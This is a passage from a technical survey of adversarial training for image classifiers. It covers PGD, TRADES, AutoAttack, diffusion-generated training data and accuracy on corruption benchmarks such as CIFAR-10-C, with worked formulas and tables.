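# Diffusion-generated training images in adversarial training and their effect on robustness to image corruptions

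## Adversarial training, diffusion models and how corruption robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers test it on images held back from training. On CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as truck, frog and ship, a good network reaches an accuracy of 95% or more. Accuracy is lower on altered images. An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed, by amounts a person would hardly notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. A corrupted image has lost quality for ordinary reasons such as fog, a moving camera, sensor noise, heavy compression or weak contrast.

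Adversarial training, the main defence against adversarial examples, trains the classifier on worst-case altered images. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and can lower it more on some corruptions, especially fog and low contrast. Since 2021, the best results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have relied on millions of extra training images from diffusion models. These images improve accuracy under attack. Few published experiments test whether they also reduce the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes on foggy, blurred, noisy or low-contrast images, and it is easy to get a wrong answer by comparing the wrong two models.

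### Training against an attacker

Standard training adjusts the network's weights θ until a loss L is small on average over the training images x. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

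δ is the change the attacker adds to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The set of permitted changes is the threat model. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The attacker picks the worst δ for the current weights, and training then adjusts the weights so that even the worst δ does little harm.

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

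xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by the same amount α. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the now-common CIFAR settings of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With these settings, a pixel value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps. The network updates its weights on the altered image only after all ten steps, which is why adversarial training is so slow.

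Mądry and colleagues found good evidence, though not proof, that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Many of the later experiments use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple identity. The error under attack equals the error on clean images plus a "boundary error", the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its decision flips. TRADES gives each part its own term:

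L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of class probabilities differ, and PGD finds the x′ that makes it largest. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ, but later work, such as *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), uses β. The second term contains no label, so it can also use unlabelled images.

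Raising the weight β lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack. With a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at a weight of 5. Two adversarially trained models may therefore differ by nearly ten points of clean accuracy because of β alone, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of extra images has to hold β fixed.

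### What AutoAttack and RobustBench measure

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. For years, weak attacks made weak defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. Its fixed step size is often unsuitable, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, can fail outright. If a network's outputs are very large, its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack can't use the gradient to find an adversarial example, even though the network is no more robust than before.

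Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when all outputs grow by the same factor. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of the image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was lower by more than ten points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than a definitive one.

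*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The leaderboard fixes the threat models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on the much larger ImageNet dataset, with a separate track for limits on the total Euclidean size of the change. It excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because standard attacks often fail on those for reasons other than real robustness. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One model on the list had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but thirty restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.4%. Such cases seem to be rare among models that meet the leaderboard's restrictions, and AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects the pattern that exposed this one.

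RobustBench also ranks models on corrupted images, but on a separate leaderboard. A high place in the attack ranking does not by itself indicate how well a model handles fog or blur.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. Late in training, robust accuracy on the test set often falls while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising, an effect called robust overfitting. Huang and colleagues consider large amounts of diffusion-generated data arguably the most effective remedy so far.

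A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. To train it, researchers add Gaussian noise of some strength σ to a real image and give the network the noisy image x and σ. The network outputs an estimate D(x, σ) of the clean image, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the original. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image completely. Many clean images could have produced the same very noisy image, and the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is their average. The network therefore returns a blurry image when the noise is strong and a close match to the original when it is weak.

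Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise at the highest strength and moves down through a series of lower ones. In the simplest version, a step from strength σ to a lower strength σ′ replaces x by

D(x, σ) + (σ′/σ) · ( x − D(x, σ) )

The term in brackets is the network's estimate of the noise, and the step keeps only the fraction σ′/σ of it. Jumping to σ′ = 0 in one step would give the blurred average. Small steps avoid this because each one determines a little more of the image (first the rough layout, then the outlines, then the texture) and narrows the range of clean images that still fit. The noise is gone after a few dozen to a thousand steps, depending on the sampler. Different starting noise leads to a different image, so the model can produce a practically endless supply of images, although all of them derive from its training images.

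Training a classifier requires labels as well as images. In class-conditional generation, the network receives the desired class as an extra input during both training and sampling, so an image generated for the class "ship" already has its label. Images generated without a class input have to be labelled with another classifier's predictions, a method called pseudo-labelling. Both methods produce some wrong labels.

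The usual yardstick for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance. A fixed network (Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet) turns every image into a list of features. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of these features over the real images, and μ′ and Σ′ the same for the generated ones. Then

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½ )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part grows when the two sets differ on average, the second when they differ in spread. FID is zero if means and covariances agree, and lower is closer. It describes whole sets and cannot grade a single image or catch a wrong label. Nor is it a reliable guide to usefulness in training: Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, repainted generated images in the style of artworks, which made their FID far worse, and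 got better classifiers from them.

### CIFAR-10-C and its relatives

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests for corrupted images: ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C as its small counterpart. They took the ordinary test images and degraded them by algorithm in 15 ways:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
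| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 types comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the test set. The benchmark also has four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark for testing only and asked researchers not to train on its corruptions. Some papers average over the 15 types and others over all 19, so their averages are not directly comparable. Siedel and colleagues report both, using the 15-type average when they compare with RobustBench.

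Corruption robustness measures average-case performance, whereas adversarial robustness measures the worst case. A corruption such as fog isn't chosen to fool the classifier, but it changes pixel values by far more than 8/255, so robustness within the small ε-ball doesn't guarantee robustness to it.

There are two ways of summing up the 75 results. RobustBench takes the plain average of the accuracies over types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves proposed the mean corruption error, or mCE, which allows for some types being harder than others. For each type c they add up the classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the reference:

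CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. Both summaries are in use, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) defines both. Converting one into the other requires the separate results for each corruption type.

Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version of the mCE that first subtracts the error on clean images. The mCE improved from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the later ResNet-50, but robustness declined slightly by the relative measure. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was more accurate on all images.

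A good score on these 15 types may also not carry over to other types. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained models on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. Accuracy on motion blur rose sharply although the training images contained no motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies look like blur. They then tried 512 combinations of image alterations in training. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, test error tended to be lower when the training alterations looked more like the corruption (rank correlation above 0.6). They therefore assembled CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar, each with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals. Several well-known augmentation methods lost much of their advantage on these benchmarks. It seems reasonable to apply the same caution to adversarial training,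 because its altered images look more like fine noise than fog.

### The corruption penalty and its two parts

Four quantities are enough for the question about generated images. Let A be a model's accuracy on the clean test set and C its corrupted accuracy, the plain average over the types and severities of a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C. The corruption drop is D = A − C. The corruption penalty P compares a standard-trained model with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, trained on the same data:

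P = C_std − C_adv

P is positive when adversarial training has made things worse on corrupted images, and it can be negative. Since C = A − D for each model,

P = (A_std − D_std) − (A_adv − D_adv) = (A_std − A_adv) + (D_adv − D_std)

The first bracketed term is the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, which also counts against the model on corrupted images. The second is how much more accuracy the adversarially trained model loses to corruption than the standard model does. This second term may well be negative, because a model with lower clean accuracy can lose less accuracy when images are corrupted.

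The first bracket is often large. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same wide network reached 95.3% clean accuracy with standard training and 84.9% with TRADES at β = 6. Papers on robust models seldom report how the architecture performs without adversarial training, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated these gaps for all of RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean gap to a standard-trained model of the same or a similar architecture was 7.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was 17.5. Where the architecture matched exactly, the gaps were 7.9 and 14.0 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure came from only ten models.

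Those gaps differ slightly from the first bracket of P, however, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from public model collections and from the papers that introduced the architectures. A robust model trained on millions of generated images is therefore compared with a standard model trained on none, and generated images might have raised the standard model's accuracy too.

The same objection applies to corrupted accuracy, and it decides what a proper experiment looks like. Mark models trained without generated data with 0 and models trained with it with g. The change in the penalty is

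P_g − P_0 = (C_std,g − C_std,0) − (C_adv,g − C_adv,0)

This is a difference of differences. Generated data reduce the penalty only if they help the adversarially trained model more than they help the standard one. An experiment that adds them only to adversarial training measures the effect on the adversarially trained model (the second bracket) but not the effect on the standard model (the first). Measuring both requires four models with the same architecture, one for each type of training with and without generated data. The two that use generated data should use the same generated images and the same original-to-generated ratio, which is the share of each training batch that comes from the real dataset.

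An example with invented numbers, all in per cent, makes the trap visible:

| Invented model | Robust accuracy | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no generated data | 0 | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| Adversarial, no generated data | 52 | 85 | 77 | 8 |
| Standard, with generated data | 0 | 96 | 88 | 8 |
| Adversarial, with generated data | 60 | 89 | 80 | 9 |

Robust accuracy rises by eight points, and the adversarially trained model also gains four points on clean images and three on corrupted ones. The penalty is still eight points (85 − 77 before, 88 − 80 after). Skipping the third model and comparing the new robust model with the old standard one would give 85 − 80 = 5 and wrongly suggest that the penalty had shrunk by three points. Of the penalty's two parts, lost clean accuracy fell from 10 points to 7, but the difference between the drops rose from −2 to +1, which cancelled the gain.

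The change in P combines four measured accuracies. If each varies independently between training runs with standard deviation s, the change in P has a standard deviation of 2s. An apparent change of half a point from single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

### What one average leaves out

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) use the drop D by itself to measure robustness and call it residual robustness. They warn that it can only be used to compare models with similar clean accuracy. For example, a classifier that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 scores 10% on both clean and corrupted images, so its drop is zero.

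Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way round this. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on a changed test set for 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a curve, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any level of clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its height above the curve:

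ρ = (accuracy on the changed test set) − b(clean accuracy)

where b is the fitted curve. (Taori and colleagues call the curve β; it has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES.) For corruptions, ρ is the corrupted accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

An adversarially trained model can have positive effective robustness and still have a corruption penalty, P. Suppose, again with invented figures, that standard-trained models with 85% clean accuracy average 72% on corrupted images. The adversarially trained model in the second row of the table then has an effective robustness of +5 points, but its corrupted accuracy is eight points below that of the standard-trained alternative. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they tested whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained models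 had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same ResNet-50 architecture without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness; applied to corrupted images and adversarial training, it is P with the sign reversed. P is the relevant measure for choosing a classifier to deploy, while effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether a training method does anything beyond changing clean accuracy.

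Both measures start from an average over corruption types, which can stay the same even when results on individual types change. If a method gains ten points on each of the three noise types, loses fifteen on both fog and contrast, and leaves the other ten types unchanged, the mean over all 15 does not change. Real models do behave unevenly across corruption types. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, and measured the drops in performance of 21 models on each corruption. Drops on two corruptions from the same category had a mean correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories, so a model's result on blur is a poor guide to its result on changed lighting.

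The decomposition of P also holds for each corruption type separately, with C and D calculated for that type alone. Clean accuracy is the same for all types, so losing it adds an equal amount to the penalty on noise, blur and fog. If the penalty is larger on fog than on noise, the whole difference must come from the drops.

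## What adversarial training does to corrupted images without generated data

The first measurements of the corruption penalty had opposite signs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared an ordinary wide network on CIFAR-10-C with the adversarially trained one that Mądry's group had released. The ordinary network reached 76.3% corrupted accuracy and the adversarially trained one 80.9%, a penalty of −4.6 points, so adversarial training helped. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, made the same kind of comparison on ImageNet-C and found a penalty of about ten points. A standard ResNet-50 reached 39.2% and an adversarially trained one 29.1%, while for the deeper ResNet-152 the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%.

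The two papers agree that adversarial training reduces accuracy on fog and low contrast. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, it cut the ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on low contrast, and the ResNet-152 scored similarly low (4.6% and 9.3%). Ford and colleagues found smaller losses that grew with severity, from about eight points on both corruptions at the mildest setting to 32 points on fog and 30 on contrast at the strongest. Most of the loss at the mildest setting is presumably lost clean accuracy, since a mild corruption changes little.

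The results differ on the other corruptions, most of all on noise. Adversarial training improved Ford and colleagues' network by 15 to 24 points on each noise type. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 8 to 11 points on each, and the ResNet-152 stayed level on two and lost about five points on the third. Pixelation was the only corruption on which both ImageNet networks clearly improved.

Lower clean accuracy explains the average penalty on ImageNet-C but not most of the penalty on fog. Rusak and colleagues report clean accuracies of 75.2% for the standard ResNet-50 and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one, a gap of 14.7 points. The average corruption drop D was 4.6 points smaller after adversarial training (31.4 against 36.0), so the penalty P was 14.7 − 4.6 = 10.1 points. On fog, D rose from 29.4 points to 54.7, which accounts for 25 of the 40 points of penalty.

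File compression may account for some of the difference in noise, because ImageNet-C is distributed as JPEG files and CIFAR-10-C as uncompressed arrays. Ford and colleagues found that training an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the noise in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published JPEG files. However, they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test this way, and Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained networks scored 57% or more on the compressed files. The strength of the attack each network trained against is a more important difference.

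### The training radius

Most papers that tested adversarially trained models on corruptions used downloaded models. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that nobody had adjusted the radius ε, the largest change the attacker may make during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii, with only flips and crops as augmentation. A single gradient step was enough to find the attack at small radii. They used ten-step PGD at 8/255 because a network trained on one-step attacks of that size can learn to resist only those attacks.

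Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.5% with standard training. With adversarial training, it was 82.7% at ε = 1/255 (8.2 points higher) and 73.8% at the usual ε = 8/255 (0.7 points lower).

At a radius of 1/255, the network lost only 1.8 points of clean accuracy (95.1% to 93.3%), while the accuracy it lost to corruption nearly halved, from 20.5 points to 10.6. A larger radius lowers clean accuracy further, and past a certain point the loss to corruption no longer shrinks enough to make up for it. When Kireev and colleagues limited the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change instead, corrupted accuracy rose from 74.6% with no attack during training to 83.4% at a radius of 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at 0.5, the value most papers on ℓ2 attacks use, and to 73.7% at 1.

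These radii are comparable in size to the ℓ∞ ones. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of (8/255)·√3072 ≈ 1.74, and a change of 1/255 gives about 0.22. For both kinds of limit, the best radius for corruptions is several times smaller than the one used on the attack leaderboards.

Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could overstate the gain. When they used the benchmark's four extra corruptions instead, the chosen radius stayed the same for each CIFAR-10 method. A larger network, WRN-28-10, also improved, from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training at its best radius.

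Robustness to attacks doesn't extend much beyond the radius used in training, as Kireev and colleagues note, so the network that does best on corruptions is unlikely to withstand attacks of 8/255. The robust-accuracy records are at 8/255, so the relevant baseline for generated data is the penalty on corrupted images at that radius.

Tuning the radius helped only slightly on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ∞ radius raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7%, and their best ℓ2 radius raised it to 48.4%. Tuning avoided the loss that Rusak and colleagues had found but gave almost none of the gain seen on CIFAR-10. It seems likely that an untuned radius caused much of the ten-point loss on ImageNet-C, and that something about the dataset, perhaps image size or the number of classes, keeps the benefit small even with a well-chosen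 radius.

### The penalty for each corruption on CIFAR-10

The table gives the penalty P for each corruption, in points, calculated from the accuracies in the two CIFAR-10 papers. A positive number means adversarial training made the classifier worse. Ford and colleagues used a wide network and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Kireev and colleagues give results for each corruption only for their ℓ2-trained ResNet-18.

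| Corruption | Ford: standard accuracy (%) | Ford: P at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Kireev: standard accuracy (%) | Kireev: P at ℓ2 0.1 | Kireev: P at ℓ2 0.5 | Kireev: P at ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | – | – | 47.1 | −36.3 | −36.7 | −31.3 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | −23.5 | 60.1 | −26.3 | −25.0 | −19.5 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | −15.5 | 51.5 | −23.6 | −28.2 | −23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | −19.0 | – | – | – | – |
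| Defocus blur | 85.5 | +2.0 | 83.8 | −3.3 | +0.1 | +5.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | −29.1 | 56.6 | −20.6 | −24.9 | −20.1 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | +0.7 | 79.1 | −3.2 | −0.9 | +3.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | −2.9 | 79.7 | −6.3 | −3.0 | +1.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | −6.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Snow | 83.3 | +0.7 | 82.8 | −3.8 | +1.5 | +7.8 |
| Frost | – | – | 80.6 | −6.3 | +0.9 | +9.1 |
| Fog | 90.4 | +17.7 | 88.5 | +11.0 | +27.0 | +34.4 |
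| Brightness | 94.0 | +6.9 | 93.3 | +1.3 | +7.9 | +14.3 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | +15.2 | 76.4 | +12.9 | +25.9 | +32.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | +3.0 | 84.4 | −2.5 | +2.0 | +7.3 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | −11.3 | 76.7 | −13.2 | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | −8.2 | 79.3 | −10.9 | −7.4 | −2.2 |
| **Mean of the 15 types** | 76.3 | −4.6 | 74.6 | −8.8 | −4.8 | +0.9 |
| **Mean without noise** | 80.7 | −1.0 | 80.1 | −3.7 | +1.6 | +7.5 |

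(Kireev and colleagues print two values for the standard network on snow, 82.8% and 84.7%. The table uses the first, which fits their average.)

At the usual radius of 8/255, the mean penalty on CIFAR-10 is negative or within a point of zero. It is −4.6 in Ford and colleagues' comparison and +0.7 in Kireev and colleagues', who attribute the difference to the architecture and training settings. Each comparison has only one pair of networks, so it's hard to say more about the sign at this radius. At small radii, the penalty is clearly negative.

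The results are more consistent for individual corruptions. In every column, the penalty is positive for fog, contrast and brightness and negative for noise, frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. For snow, frost, elastic distortion and most of the blurs, it changes from negative (a gain) to positive (a loss) as the radius grows.

The mean change is therefore positive largely because of noise, on which a standard network does badly. Without the three noise types, Ford and colleagues' gain shrinks to one point, and without frosted-glass blur as well, it becomes a loss of 1.5 points. Someone whose cameras work in fog and never produce grainy images could reasonably call adversarial training harmful based on the same data.

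Lower accuracy on clean images explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on fog and contrast. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the network lost 1.5 points on clean images, 11.0 on fog and 12.9 on contrast. More than four fifths of the loss on each corruption therefore came from a larger drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. Even at a radius of 0.01, the smallest that Kireev and colleagues tried, the network lost 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. The exact sizes of these losses are somewhat uncertain, since the two standard networks differ by almost 16 points on contrast before any adversarial training.

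### Why noise gets easier and fog gets harder

The gain on noise follows from geometry. Let d be the distance from an image to the nearest point where a linear classifier changes its decision, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and that component also has standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is therefore

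μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 0.23 away from the image, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies about 5.5 away. Moving the boundary twice as far off would cut the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away by just such small distances, which is how it can protect against random noise many times larger than the attack.

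Real networks aren't linear, but most of those Ford and colleagues measured came close to this relation. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with a boundary farther away than its error rate in noise would predict. The argument covers only random noise. Ford and colleagues left to later work the explanation for corruptions such as fog, which changes every image in a similar, highly structured way.

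Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied model robustness in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next, such as fur or grain. Both are useful for classification. On ImageNet, networks that saw only the highest frequencies classified more than half of the images correctly, although those images look almost blank to a person. Networks that saw only low frequencies, which appear as soft blobs of colour, classified over 30% correctly.

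To find out which frequencies a classifier depends on, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time:

X′ = X + r · v · Uᵢⱼ

Uᵢⱼ is a single wave pattern with norm 1, and i and j give its frequency in the two directions of the image. v sets the wave's size, and r is +1 or −1 at random. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4 and measured the error rate on 1,000 test images for each wave. Plotting the error against i and j, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, gives an error map of the network. They drew maps for a standard network, an adversarially trained network and a network trained with Gaussian noise.

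The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two resisted high-frequency waves far better, but the low-frequency area at the center of their maps where they made few errors was smaller. Yin and colleagues then added random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, keeping its total size the same. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others. With high-frequency noise, it made far more errors than they did.

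Fog and contrast fit this pattern, because they mostly alter low frequencies. For contrast the reason takes one line of algebra. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value towards the mean brightness m by a factor c between 0 and 1, so

C(X) − X = −(1 − c)(X − m)

The change is a scaled-down negative of the image, so it is mostly low-frequency, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is high-frequency by comparison. Blur mainly removes fine detail.

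Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to high-frequency corruptions and less resistant to low-frequency ones because it changes which parts of the image the network uses. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks on a standard network consist largely of high-frequency changes, so adversarial training discourages the network from using fine detail. The network then relies more on coarse structure, and corruptions that disturb coarse structure do more harm. The best evidence for this step comes from an experiment without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues filtered the input to an otherwise ordinary network so that it received only the lower frequencies, and it too got better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast.

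However, frequency can't fully explain these results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. Brightening a whole image is about as low-frequency as a change can be, yet its penalty is well below that of fog or contrast in every column of the table.

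One possible reason is that fog and low contrast also shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image, whereas brightening mostly preserves them. A network that has learned to ignore every change of up to 8/255 has to rely on larger differences, and a faded image has fewer of them. This would explain why training on fog noise fails, since added noise doesn't fade the image. None of these experiments tests this conjecture.

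### Perceptual distance, AugMix and the choice of baseline

A limit on pixel changes is a crude way of saying that two images look alike. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a limit based on LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures how differently two images activate the layers of a neural network:

d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l and αₗ is its weight. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the limit itself depends on a network. Kireev and colleagues got round this by attacking the layers directly. Suppose for simplicity that only one layer counts, and write the classifier as h(φ(x)), where φ computes that layer's output and h does the rest. The exact problem is to find an altered image x + δ that maximizes the loss while φ(x + δ) stays within ε of φ(x). The relaxed problem is

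max over ‖δ̃‖₂ ≤ ε of L( h(φ(x) + δ̃), y )

The attacker now adds δ̃ directly to the layer's output and no longer has to find an image that would produce it. When several layers are used, each gets its own δ̃ and limit, and a single gradient step computes every δ̃. Kireev and colleagues call this method relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, or RLAT. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, 9.4 hours with an earlier LPIPS-based method, and 0.8 hours with standard training.

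RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 and 82.7% for ℓ∞ training. The standard deviation across three random seeds was 0.2 points, so the advantage over ℓ2 training is small but probably real. On fog and contrast, RLAT was about a point worse than ℓ2 training. AdvProp, an older method that mixes clean and adversarial images and keeps separate normalisation layers for each, did far better on both. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it almost eliminated the drop in accuracy on fog (88.2% against 88.5% for the standard network) and reduced the drop on contrast to 7.8 points, but it lost part of the gain on noise. Its average accuracy was 82.9%.

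The size of these gains depends heavily on the augmentation already used to train the standard network. Kireev and colleagues added RLAT to training that already used strong augmentation: DeepAugment, which distorts training images with an image-to-image network, and AugMix, which blends several chains of simple alterations such as rotation and posterizing. One version of AugMix adds a consistency term (JSD) that penalizes different predictions for differently altered copies of one image.

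| Other augmentation | Clean accuracy without / with RLAT (%) | Corrupted accuracy without RLAT (%) | Corrupted accuracy with RLAT (%) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 95.1 / 93.1 | 74.6 | 84.1 | −9.5 |
| DeepAugment | 94.1 / 93.6 | 85.3 | 87.8 | −2.5 |
| AugMix | 95.0 / 94.8 | 86.6 | 88.5 | −1.9 |
| AugMix with JSD | 95.0 / 94.8 | 88.6 | 89.6 | −1.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix alone beats RLAT alone and loses almost no clean accuracy. Most of the gain from adversarial training is therefore available with little loss of clean accuracy, and a penalty of −9.5 points reflects the standard network's poor augmentation as much as the adversarially trained network. The pattern was different on ImageNet-100, where RLAT added 1.3 points without augmentation, 2.5 on top of AugMix and 1.8 with the consistency term.

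Kireev and colleagues also tuned the radii behind these results to do well on corruptions. At 8/255, adversarial training gave the plain ResNet-18 no gain, so it would trail a standard network trained with AugMix by about 13 points (86.6 − 73.8). Only the standard network uses AugMix in that comparison, so it doesn't show how AugMix or generated images would affect a network trained at 8/255.

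## The first results with generated images, 2021

The first extra images added to adversarial training were real. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and theory suggested that a classifier needs far more examples to resist attacks than to recognise ordinary images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) asked whether the additional examples need labels.

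They first worked out the answer for a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers equal to yμ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed list that the classifier has to learn. Multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results gives an estimate of μ. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for useful accuracy on unattacked data. If an attacker can shift every number by ε, the classifier needs roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. With ε = 0.1 and d a million times n₀, that factor is 10, ignoring constants and a logarithm.

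Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples can be unlabelled. A first classifier, trained on the n₀ labelled examples, guesses a label ỹ for each of the others. Averaging then gives

average of ỹx = (average of ỹy) · μ + (average of the noise)

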